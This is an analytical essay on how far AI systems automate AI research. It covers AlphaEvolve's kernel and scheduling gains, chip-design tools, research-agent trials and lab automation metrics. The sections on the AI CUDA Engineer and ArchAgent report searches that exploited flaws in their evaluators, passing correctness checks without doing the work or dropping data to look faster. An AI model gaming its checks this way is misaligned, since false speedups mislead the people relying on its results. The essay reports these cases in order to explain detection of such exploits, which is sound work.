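3. The system applies the edit and runs the new program through the evaluation function, starting with small tests that eliminate faulty versions early.
4. It adds promising programs to the database, which keeps a variety of designs as well as the best ones.

The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick proposals and Gemini 2.0 Pro for fewer, better ones. DeepMind's previous system, FunSearch, needed millions of proposals to evolve one short function, and larger language models didn't help it. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, can rewrite hundreds of lines, and did better with the mix of models than with a small model alone. A better Gemini should therefore make AlphaEvolve better at finding improvements. The system also evolves some of the instructions in its own prompts, but people still write the evaluation function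 and the rest of the search procedure.

### A 23 percent gain that saves 1 percent

Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve on a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini. A chip's fast memory is too small for large matrices, so the kernel divides them into tiles. If it multiplies two n × n matrices using square tiles of side b, it loads each number about n/b times. For n = 8,192, that means 64 loads with tiles of side 128 and 32 loads with tiles of side 256. Larger tiles save time until they no longer fit in the fast memory. The best tile size depends on the chip, the matrix shapes and the operations around the kernel.

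Engineers had written a rule that chooses the tile size for each input shape. Novikov and colleagues collected shapes from actual use, let AlphaEvolve improve the rule on half of them, and kept the other half for testing. The search timed every version of the rule on real chips. AlphaEvolve could change only the tiling, so the kernel still computed the same product.

The new rule made the kernel 23 percent faster on average and reduced Gemini's training time by 1 percent. The search took days. The same work used to take engineers several months according to Novikov and colleagues, or weeks according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement published alongside their paper.

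The two percentages differ because the kernel accounts for only a small part of training. If a component takes a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, then

new total time = 1 − f + f/s

With a kernel speedup of s = 1.23 and a new total training time of 0.99, the kernel's original share of training time, f, is about 0.053, assuming that the average speedup applies to the shapes in the training run. Even an infinitely fast kernel would therefore have saved only about 5 percent of the training time. A second 23 percent speedup would save only 0.8 percent of the original time, because the first one already reduced the kernel's share.

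A saving of 1 percent also contributes little to the next improvement. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, 1 percent more training compute makes research only about 0.6 percent more productive. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, ordinary progress produces a 1 percent gain in about three days.

The tiling rule is clearly incremental tuning, since the search adjusted one choice in a kernel whose form stayed fixed. AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical discovery is more like a step change. It is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the record set by Volker Strassen's 1969 method. Applied repeatedly to blocks of larger n × n matrices, the new method needs on the order of n^2.79 multiplications instead of n^2.81.

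This method slightly slows the growth in the number of multiplications as matrices get larger. For matrices with 16,384 rows, it uses about 13 percent fewer multiplications than Strassen's method, but methods of this kind require extra additions and data movement that can cancel the saving. The reported gain in Gemini's training came from tiling, not from this method.

### Recovering stranded computers

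AlphaEvolve also improved the rule that helps Borg, Google's cluster management system, assign jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job even if half its processing capacity is idle. The new rule gives each available machine a score, and Borg favors the highest:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processing capacity that the job needs, and m is the share of its free memory. The last two terms give higher scores to machines on which these shares are similar. A machine with c and m both at 0.5 scores −3, while one with c at 0.2 and m at 0.8 scores −5.25, so Borg would rank the first machine higher.

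Novikov and colleagues developed the rule in a simulator, using records of past workloads, and then tested it on recent data that the search had not used. After Google installed the rule on all its machines, it recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources. Google had been using it for over a year by May 2025.

This is unusually good evidence of a real gain, because measurements after deployment confirmed the simulation. The gain is also a large amount of computing power for a company of Google's size. But a scheduler can recover only capacity that would otherwise be stranded. Genewein and colleagues also estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, which is about 0.7 percent every six days.

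### Later results depend on the starting point

*JAXBench* (2026) gives AI systems 50 tasks on TPUs, Google's AI chips, and tests whether they can write faster kernels than Google's XLA compiler produces. On five of the tasks, the best kernels it reports with Gemini 3.1 Pro were 1.4 to 9.6 times as fast as XLA's. The best attention kernel was 4.5 times as fast.

AlphaEvolve's gain on attention was much smaller, at 32 percent, because it started from FlashAttention, an efficient method that engineers had already implemented as a custom kernel. The two experiments used different chips and settings, but the contrast suggests that much of a large speedup over a compiler comes from matching what engineers can do by hand.

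The *JAXBench* results also show the value of feedback. The model found a correct kernel for only one of the five tasks when it made 144 independent attempts at each, but for four when it could revise its earlier attempts. Two other, more elaborate methods succeeded on all five.

*KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that a system at Meta achieved speedups of 1.5 to 2 times on production workloads and cut development time from weeks to hours. In one case, the system combined a matrix multiplication with the normalization step after it, so that intermediate results could stay in fast memory. Human experts might have thought of this, but they would have needed a lot of trial and error to find the right tile sizes. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports that better tiling alone reduced the running time of a common matrix multiplication kernel by 6.55 percent on Huawei's Ascend chips.

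Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report published in May, says the system has become a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. It also says the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. This gain is far larger than the 1 percent cut in Gemini's training time, probably because Klarna's code had more room for improvement, though the report doesn't describe that code. The report gives no new figure for Gemini's training time.

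### From 3 times to 52 times on the same code

Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, and the result must pass fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

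The starting code trains a small language model on an ordinary processor instead of the specialized chips used for large models. A 52-fold speedup is possible only if the original code ran at less than 2 percent of the speed the machine could achieve. The test therefore measures how well Claude can optimize very inefficient code.

The series is still good evidence that the later models are better at this work. Every model gets the same code, so the series would be a swap test for one narrow skill if the models also had equal budgets. Anthropic describes the later result as superhuman, but the human estimate covers only the time a person needs to reach a fourfold speedup. A person with several weeks might get much further.

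The 52-fold figure can't be applied to frontier training, where engineers have already done much of this work. If a large training run already uses 40 percent of its chips' arithmetic capacity, a rewrite that leaves the arithmetic unchanged can make the run at most 2.5 times as fast. Large runs also lose time to communication among thousands of chips and to hardware failures, which don't arise in a small program on one processor. And a program that runs faster but performs the same training steps is not a better learning algorithm, because the model learns no more from each token than before.

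### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels for NVIDIA chips. Sakana reported speedups of 10 to 100 times over common operations in PyTorch, a standard software library for AI. Other programmers soon tested the published kernels and found that some of the claimed speedups were false, and that one kernel with a very large reported speedup was slower than the original.

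Sakana's search had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels pass the correctness check without doing the required computation. Sakana acknowledged the problem, strengthened its tests and revised its claims. A lucky score usually disappears when someone repeats the test, but an exploit works every time, so repeating the same test makes the false result look confirmed.

Calculating a chip's limits can reveal some false speedups. Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices by the ordinary method takes about 1.1 × 10¹² operations. On a chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, this takes at least 1.1 milliseconds. If a kernel that supposedly uses the ordinary method finishes in 0.1 milliseconds, it must have skipped most of the work.

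Developers can also restrict what the search can change. In *SLAI T-Rex*, the agent can read the accuracy test but can't edit it. That prevents tampering, though a kernel could still exploit a flaw in the test. The tiling search for Gemini avoided most of this problem because AlphaEvolve could not change the mathematical operation. For the attention kernel, where AlphaEvolve had more freedom, the system compared every version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

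### Circuits and cache policies

AlphaEvolve's first reported contribution to a chip was small. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a TPU, and the chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. Other design software independently found the same improvement at a later stage. In the 2026 progress report, Google DeepMind quotes its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, describing an AlphaEvolve circuit as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the next generation of TPUs. The company doesn't say how much faster or more efficient the circuit made the chip.

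The best-documented results on chip design are in *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which used AlphaEvolve to design cache replacement policies. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds data a processor may soon need again. When it is full, the policy determines what to discard. One simple policy, LRU, discards whatever has gone unused for longest. ArchAgent could rewrite the whole policy, and a simulator measured how many instructions the processor completed per clock cycle.

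ArchAgent's best policy, found in two days, made the simulated processor 8.2 percent faster than LRU did on 11 workloads from Google's data centers. SHiP, the best earlier policy on these workloads, was 2.9 percent faster than LRU, so ArchAgent's policy improved on it by 5.3 percentage points. The new policy resembles SHiP but learns each time the processor accesses the cache, while SHiP learns only when data leaves it. This change is a new mechanism and not just a different setting, though the policy is still a familiar kind of design.

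People had done less to optimize cache replacement policies for these workloads. Mockingjay, the best human-made policy on the older SPEC 2006 benchmark, was 9.5 percent slower than LRU on them. Researchers have competed on SPEC 2006 for years, and ArchAgent took 18 days to beat Mockingjay there by 0.9 percent. Gupta and colleagues estimate that people took three to five times as long to make comparable gains, based on development times that the inventors of earlier policies gave them.

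ArchAgent then tuned 13 numbers in its SPEC policy separately for each workload and gained another 1.5 percent in less than eight days. This was a larger gain than the policy's new mechanisms had produced.

All these gains come from simulations. For the Google workloads, Gupta and colleagues chose the best policy using short runs and checked it on longer runs of the same 11 workloads, so they didn't test it on any others. The policies are for general-purpose processors, so they would affect AI training only indirectly.

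ArchAgent, like the AI CUDA Engineer, exploited its evaluator. One early policy seemed to beat Mockingjay by 3 to 4 percent because it sent some writes around the cache, which the simulator didn't support. The data in those writes was lost, and the processor appeared faster because it had less work to do. Compiling the simulator for speed had removed its check for this error. Gupta and colleagues also had to check by hand that real hardware could implement the final policies, so people remained a bottleneck even though the search was automatic.

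### The dispute over chip layout

Researchers still disagree about how well Google DeepMind's chip-layout system, AlphaChip, works. It arranges a chip's large components, mainly blocks of memory, and their placement affects wire length, speed and power use. In 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that the system used reinforcement learning to produce, in under six hours, layouts as good as or better than those of human experts. Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of TPUs.

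In 2023, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, reproduced as much of the method as they could and found that a commercial design tool and simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, generally did better. Google's researchers replied that the comparison was unfair because the reproduced system had not first trained on other chip layouts and had used much less computing power. Critics also object that Google's strongest evidence comes from private chip designs, so outsiders can't repeat the tests.

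Google's continued use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its layouts are practical, but not that they are better than what a well-tuned commercial tool would produce for the same chips. To settle that, someone would have to compare the two on the same designs, counting the computing time for AlphaChip's earlier training. Even if Google is right about the system's advantage, AlphaChip arranges components that engineers have already designed, and the resulting chip still has to go through the rest of the design process and manufacturing before it can help train a better AI.

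## Trials of AI agents on open-ended AI research

In the kernel and chip projects, people chose what to improve and wrote the test for it. A research agent, an AI system that plans, codes, runs and interprets experiments over many steps, can make more of these choices itself. It could use that freedom to look for a new learning algorithm or only to tune learning rates.

### Editing one training script

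Andrej Karpathy released a small demonstration of such an agent, called autoresearch, in March 2026. *AutoResearch-RL* (Jain, Yadav and Kotian, 2026) describes its loop. The agent, a language model, edits the file that trains a small language model on a single chip, then runs the file for five minutes. It keeps the edit if the resulting model predicts held-out text better than the best one so far, and otherwise restores the earlier code. It can complete nearly 100 runs in eight hours.

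The agent may replace the architecture or the optimizer, since both are in the file it edits, but in practice it mostly tunes settings. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Fabio Ferreira and colleagues in which the agent's edits behaved like a search over settings. The edits also gave worse results than CMA-ES and TPE, two standard programs that choose settings from earlier scores without any knowledge of AI. The five-minute runs may be part of the reason, because they hide any advantage that takes longer to appear.

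The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark (2025) tested agents on the easier task of reproducing improvements that people had already made. Its 19 tasks come from successive records in a public contest to train a GPT-2-sized model as fast as possible. In each task, the agent received the code behind one record and had to match the next record's speed, sometimes with hints as detailed as a short paper. The reasoning models of the time struggled even with the hints, so they had trouble implementing ideas as well as finding them.

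That difficulty has since shrunk. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) lists a May 2026 project by Prime Intellect, which reported that its agents had beaten a human baseline on the same contest. The agents ran a large automated search over training configurations. Their success is evidence of better engineering, but the method was still large-scale tuning.

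### Ten training algorithms to improve

Chi and colleagues built AI4AI-Bench to distinguish changes in how a training run is carried out from changes in how the model learns. They chose ten research codebases, each with a different kind of algorithm, such as fine-tuning on examples, reinforcement learning or making a model forget selected facts. An agent had four hours on one NVIDIA B300 chip to improve the algorithm, and could check its ideas with a quick substitute test. Chi and colleagues then kept only the agent's code, ran it from scratch for up to 12 hours, and scored the resulting model with an evaluation the agent could not run. They ran and scored the original code the same way as a baseline.

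The trials covered six systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at several levels of reasoning effort, for 29 configurations in total. The table shows six of the ten tasks.

| Task | Measure | Original code | Best of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | Share solved | 0.170 | 1.00 |
| Removing 70 percent of a model's weights | Perplexity (lower is better) | 53.4 | 13.0 |
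| Image generation | Aesthetic score | 5.84 | 17.7 |
| Averaging 72 image models | Accuracy | 0.686 | 0.701 |
| Learning mathematics from a teacher model | Accuracy | 0.436 | 0.449 |
| Fine-tuning on programming problems | Share of attempts that pass | 0.127 | 0.138 |

The measures have different units, so Chi and colleagues convert each to a scale on which the original algorithm scores 0.1 and the best possible result scores 1. The average over all 290 attempts was 0.166, and the best system, Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 attempts, the agent made the algorithm worse or returned nothing usable.

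The scale makes the agents look weaker than they were. For the task of removing weights, a score of 1 requires a perplexity of 1, which no language model can reach because it means predicting every word of a text with certainty. Cutting perplexity from 53.4 to 13.0 is a large improvement but scores only 0.42.

The gains were also more uneven than the averages suggest. On the programming task, only two of the 29 configurations beat the original code, the better one by about one percentage point. The largest gains came where the original method had an obvious weakness, as with many of the kernels. The image generation result is doubtful because the training optimizes for scores from the same kind of automatic judge that gives the final score.

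### What the agents changed

A language model read each submission and classified the changes. Of the 263 submissions with changes it could classify, 141 changed only how training was run, such as its length, the learning rate or which saved version to keep. The other 122 changed how the trained model learns, through the loss, the update rule, the training data or a new source of feedback.

Submissions that changed the learning itself averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Without the Sokoban task, the averages are 0.182 and 0.128. As Chi and colleagues point out, the stronger agents changed the learning more often, which probably explains some of the gap.

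The share of submissions that changed the learning rose from 8 percent at the lowest reasoning effort setting to 64 percent at the highest, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Part of the rise in score came from having fewer failed attempts at higher settings. Nineteen attempts scored zero because they produced no usable model, and 12 of those were at the two lowest settings. More effort also didn't help every system. Opus 5 solved all the Sokoban puzzles at its three lower settings but fewer than a quarter at its two highest, with one attempt at each setting.

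The perfect Sokoban scores came from replacing the learning algorithm. The original code used reinforcement learning with GRPO. The agents instead generated puzzles, computed the best move at every step and trained the model to imitate those moves. The change had a very large effect, and an ordinary search over GRPO's settings would not have found it. But imitation learning is an old method, and it works here because a program can solve the puzzles. It would not work on a problem that nobody can solve yet, because there would be no correct moves to imitate.

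Chi and colleagues' other two examples are similar. One agent took a procedure that only deleted weights and added further training, which let the remaining weights adjust. Another, working on the average of 72 models, first built a tool that cut the time to test a combination from about 190 seconds to 0.38 seconds. It then compared five ways of combining the models, and the two best were a known greedy method and weights learned by gradient descent. Building the tool was good research practice, but the resulting algorithm was conventional. Chi and colleagues conclude that the agents "recover a competent default rather than design past one".

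A reader's sense of what is conventional is a poor measure of novelty, and *When AI Designs AI* (2026) proposes a more systematic one. Language models first summarize the human methods for a task and draft a space of possible designs. Experts then correct the draft. Every human method gets a position in that space, so researchers can compare an agent's design with the most similar human methods. This should work well for recognizing new combinations of known parts, but a design with a wholly new part would have no position until someone extended the space.

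### Two questions from unpublished papers

AI4AI-Bench gives agents a score to improve. Much research starts without a score, and the researcher has to decide what evidence would answer the question. To test agents on this kind of research, Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two not-yet-published papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent worked on each question without seeing the original paper and wrote its own. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

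One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be separated, measured and controlled by changing its weights. The other was about models that predict from tables of data, such as medical records. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when such a model becomes less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the right answers.

The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source harness called OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 of language-model use, credit for renting chips, and web access. People fixed a fault in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but made no research decisions.

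The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When Kirgis and colleagues surveyed collaborators beforehand, most expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The median estimate among all those surveyed was a 30 percent chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance.

Neither did. The paper on personality traits scored 2 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the one on tables scored 1. Both reviewers objected to the choice of data and experiments, the lack of an original contribution, and the dense, heavily qualified prose. For the paper on personality traits, the agent picked its five main traits by hand and trained on a small dataset without justifying its size. For the paper on tables, it tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and claimed that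 no such signal could. It also built an alarm that used only the model's predictions. The alarm beat two published methods on artificial changes in the data, but on real changes its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where guessing scores 0.5.

### How the runs went wrong

Both authors said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. The agents went wrong when they tested these hypotheses. They began with the most ambitious one, ran a small experiment, took a negative result as final and moved on to something more modest. If a small experiment detects a real effect only 30 percent of the time, an agent that tests three good ideas once each will reject all three about a third of the time.

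The agent working on traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then stuck with a negative conclusion, with about 100 hours left before the original deadline. Both finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent.

Each agent could send drafts to a second AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance. This reviewer also raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents kept their approach and responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They could start again with a fresh copy of the agent that knew nothing of the failed approach, but they rarely did.

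To check whether OpenClaw was the cause, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. That agent found a dataset with real changes, which was a clear improvement. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left when it found one worth testing on a larger scale. Its experiments were again too small, and it made no novel contribution. The similar outcome with another company's model makes a fault in one harness a less likely explanation.

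They also tried using AI to improve the research procedure. They gave Claude Fable 5 the logs of earlier trial runs and asked it to revise the OpenClaw setup to prevent the same failures. It made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none seemed to fix the main problems. This task is close to the kind of self-improvement that the strong hypothesis needs, although Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research.

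Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The reviewers had also spent months on their own approaches, which may have made them harder to please. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that several of them are known for doubting that recursive self-improvement is near. No person attempted either question in six days, so we don't know how a good researcher would have done under the same limits. The agents also had to submit a paper, which may have encouraged them to write up a negative result.

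AI-written papers have done better in blind review. One of three papers by Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes, and that conference reviewing is very noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

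### Ten weeks on one architecture

Both agents in the NeurIPS trial gave up on ideas too soon. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes an agent that instead kept working on the same idea long after it had stopped producing useful results. The agent, a general-purpose language model that the paper doesn't name, worked for about ten weeks and used roughly 2,400 chip-hours.

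The agent's task was to improve an unusual transformer for recognizing images. Ordinary vision transformers use attention to compare different parts of an image, but this one had to use it to compare channels instead, which are the different features that the network computes across the whole image. Most published techniques are for ordinary vision transformers, so the agent couldn't simply copy them.

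The agent tested about 100 changes, one at a time. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, accuracy rose from 69.67 to 96.59 percent. Nearly 80 percent of that gain came from the first change, which added a feedforward layer to each attention block. These layers are standard in transformers, but the starting design lacked them. Gains nearly stopped after 13 experiments. Only six of the next 29 changes passed, with an average gain of 0.17 points.

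Even those gains may not all be real. The agent kept any change that raised the score, including one that raised it by only 0.01 percentage points, or one image in a test set of 10,000. At 95 percent accuracy, the sampling error on a test set of that size is about 0.2 points. The repeated selection that makes the null loop appear to improve could also have contributed to these gains.

Progress resumed when people gave the agent access to research papers and encouraged it to change the code as well as the settings. The share of experiments that changed code rose from 5 to 76 percent, and accuracy increased by another 1.5 points. Since several instructions changed at once, we can't tell how much the papers helped. The agent adapted published mechanisms, and Safdar and Saadeldin report that it invented none of its own.

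The last phase used ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Eighteen experiments produced two accepted changes and raised accuracy from 77.65 to 77.91 percent. The final design also had 20 percent more weights, which might explain the gain. The agent then tried five variations on its best design, all of which failed. It wrote in its notes several times that it should switch to a fundamentally different kind of operation, but it usually proposed another variation next. It finally tried a different operation, which also failed, and the researchers ended the project.

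The agent recorded its failures carefully but made limited use of them. It retried some rejected ideas under new conditions, sometimes successfully. For example, Mixup, which blends training images, hurt accuracy on CIFAR-10 but helped on a harder dataset with a larger model. However, the agent never returned to an earlier design to develop it in another direction, and after a bold idea failed, it proposed only small changes for several rounds.

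Safdar and Saadeldin blame much of this on the rules they had set. As in autoresearch, the agent had to keep a change if it improved the current best design and undo it if it didn't. Suppose two changes each reduce accuracy by one point alone but raise it by five points together. The agent would discard the first before it could try them together. A new architecture is likely to need several such changes at once, so the rule works against step changes whatever model is running. The agent's caution after failures is harder to blame on the rules, since they allowed another bold attempt. The trial was a single run of one agent, so how much to blame the rules and how much to blame the agent is a matter of judgment.

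### Whether research taste is the missing ability

Researchers often attribute results like these to a lack of research taste, the ability to choose problems and ideas worth pursuing. Taste matters most when each test takes a lot of time or compute. Suppose that one in 100 of an agent's ideas works, while an agent with better taste needs only ten tries on average. With five-minute tests, the first agent finds a good idea in about eight hours, so its poor taste hardly matters. If each test is a week-long training run, the first agent needs nearly two years and the second needs ten weeks. Purpose-built search systems can succeed with little taste because their tests are small.

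In their survey, Chen and colleagues divide the choice of research direction into two problems, judging whether a piece of work is good and deciding what deserves evaluation. Better automatic checks make the first easier but don't solve the second.

The trials mostly test how well agents investigate a question they have been given. In the NeurIPS experiment, people chose the questions, and the agents' first ideas were reasonable. But the agents lacked a sense of how much evidence is enough, when a result is interesting and when to start over. The researchers disagree about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, and others blame poor reasoning or a tendency to get locked into an early belief. The trials did not test taste in the sense of choosing the question. People also set the research priorities for OpenAI's automated research intern, announced in September 2026.

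Agents may be able to learn this kind of judgment, because the AI reviewers noticed many of the flaws that the human experts considered serious. The relevant knowledge was available, but the agents didn't act on it. A reliable AI reviewer could supply the reward for training better researchers. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. The AI reviewers also listed the serious flaws among many minor ones, which made it hard for the agents to tell which mattered.

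The effect of reasoning effort in AI4AI-Bench supports the same conclusion. If a higher setting makes the same model attempt deeper changes far more often, its usual tendency to attempt shallower ones can't be a fixed limit on what it can propose. However, even at the highest setting, most of the deeper attempts achieved modest gains.

Taste may also be less necessary for progress than these trials suggest. Kirgis and colleagues accept that fast progress in AI might not require open-ended research at all, and the human record on GPT-2 training shows how far people can get by working toward a fixed target. This is a good argument for large incremental gains but a weaker one for repeated step changes, because an agent looking for a step change must often pursue an idea that does worse at first or has no score to guide it.

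### How soon the results may be out of date

These trials test particular models, which newer ones replace within months. Kirgis and colleagues ran their main experiment on Opus 4.8, but Anthropic released Opus 5 before they published. OpenAI and Anthropic both released stronger models in September. AI4AI-Bench included Opus 5, which had the highest average score, so the benchmark's finding that agents mostly adjust the run is somewhat more current.

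Agents' engineering improved quickly. In 2025, they struggled to reproduce known speedups even with instructions, but a year later they could run a week-long research project without technical help. Their judgment might improve as fast, particularly if developers train models on long research tasks. But failures caused by a keep-or-undo rule would remain until someone changed the rule, even with a much better model.

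Kirgis and colleagues plan to test GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5 on a larger set of papers. They can't reuse the old test because the paper on personality traits is now public, and an agent with web access could find the answer. New questions solve that problem but make it harder to compare models over time, since some questions may be easier than others. A fair comparison would give an older and a newer model the same new questions under matched conditions, with graders who don't know which model wrote each paper.

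## Laboratory measurements and expert forecasts

Outsiders usually test released models on a handful of research questions. AI companies can measure how their newest models affect the work of whole research teams. But the figures these companies publish mostly measure how much of the work AI does or how quickly test scores rise, and incremental tuning alone could increase both.

### Lines of code and research decisions

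Anthropic reports that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the company's merged code in May 2026. This figure counts lines that went into production and that Anthropic's records attribute to Claude. Company leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code. People may write well under 20 percent of the merged code by hand, because the records have gaps and automatic code generators produce some of the remaining lines.

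The number of lines of code an idea takes is a poor guide to its importance. Softpick, one of the few recent transformer modifications that seemed to help in a fair comparison, changes one line of the attention formula. Correcting the ratio of training text to model size means changing two numbers. A tool for tracking experiments can run to thousands of lines without changing how any model learns. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but fixing such errors doesn't give Claude a better learning algorithm.

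The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Suppose writing code used to take 40 percent of a researcher's time and now takes an eighth as long. The whole job then takes 0.6 + 0.4/8 = 0.65 times as long as before, so the researcher is only about 1.5 times as fast. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company.

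Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgment. It found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher was about to take a detour, and showed several Claude models only the work up to that point. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher chose the better next step. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. With 129 moments, each figure has a sampling error of about 4 points, so the improvement is probably real.

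The researcher had chosen badly in all these moments. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. In an equal mix of the two kinds, Mythos Preview would win roughly 42 percent of the time. The decisions were also fairly small, such as what to check next when a training run keeps crashing, and choosing which architecture to work on for a year requires a different kind of judgment.

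In a separate trial, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Methods were scored on how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which matters more here than the 97 percent because a step change has to work at larger scale.

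### Who leads the work

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It rates research and engineering tasks on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, as Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, called "leads", AI completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

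Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, and more than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above. Anthropic found no area at AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, reaching that level would require an AI to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution without human involvement.

The scale describes how people and AI divide the work, regardless of what the work produces. A search over learning rates and the invention of a new architecture would both count as AL4 if Claude did most of the task from a short instruction. If a researcher and Claude worked closely together and found the successor to the transformer, the project would count as AL3 and wouldn't raise the 26 percent.

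The share can also rise without AI taking over any work that people used to do. Suppose Claude leads one of 100 equally weighted tasks. Cheap agents then make another 34 tasks worth doing, and Claude leads all of those. It now leads 35 of 134 tasks, or 26 percent, while people do exactly what they did before. Anthropic's staff do use Claude for work that otherwise wouldn't happen, such as long-deferred cleanup, and about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. But we can't tell how much of the rise comes from such added work.

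Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method. If the method stayed the same, a rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is too large to dismiss as rating error. It is good evidence that AI is taking on longer pieces of research, which could eventually include the search for step changes.

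### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI measures similar changes but has also set named goals. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that does well-defined research under a person's direction, including work that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

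An agent can meet the definition of an intern by spending three days tuning a known method or by testing an original idea. The definition also covers only well-defined tasks, so it leaves out deciding what evidence would answer an open question, the stage of research at which both agents in the NeurIPS trial failed.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was running agents for 3.1 standard workdays for every workday of human labor. The median researcher by agent use was using over $600 of computation a day at the company's public prices. "Researcher" here includes managers and people who build infrastructure. These figures measure effort and don't show whether 3.1 days of agent work produce as much as one day of human work.

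OpenAI also sorted the tokens its coding agents produced by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, and technical help and monitoring training runs increased notably. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of the tokens. That fits OpenAI's statement that people set the research priorities, but tokens are a poor measure of planning, because a decision such as dropping recurrence from a translation model can be stated in one sentence, while the code to test it is far longer.

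The agents' success rate is more informative. It generally rose between January and July on tasks of several lengths. Another AI judged whether the agents succeeded, and the rate covers only tasks whose outcome OpenAI could establish. A person still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's supply of chips had grown significantly too. A count of experiments can also be misleading. After OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons that month, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in a week. Researchers used the freed chips for other models, which made up for about 85 percent of the decline, so the total hardly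 changed even though researchers had lost access to the experiments they preferred to run.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that existing data may miss the wider consequences of automation. They propose further measures, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital. That share would show how far spending is shifting from salaries to chips, which is useful for growth models. To show whether AI produces step changes, a company would have to publish a list of the changes that went into each new model, with the compute-equivalent gain from each at several scales and a record of who or what proposed it. No company is likely to volunteer such a list, because competitors could copy the changes.

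### Thresholds that measure speed

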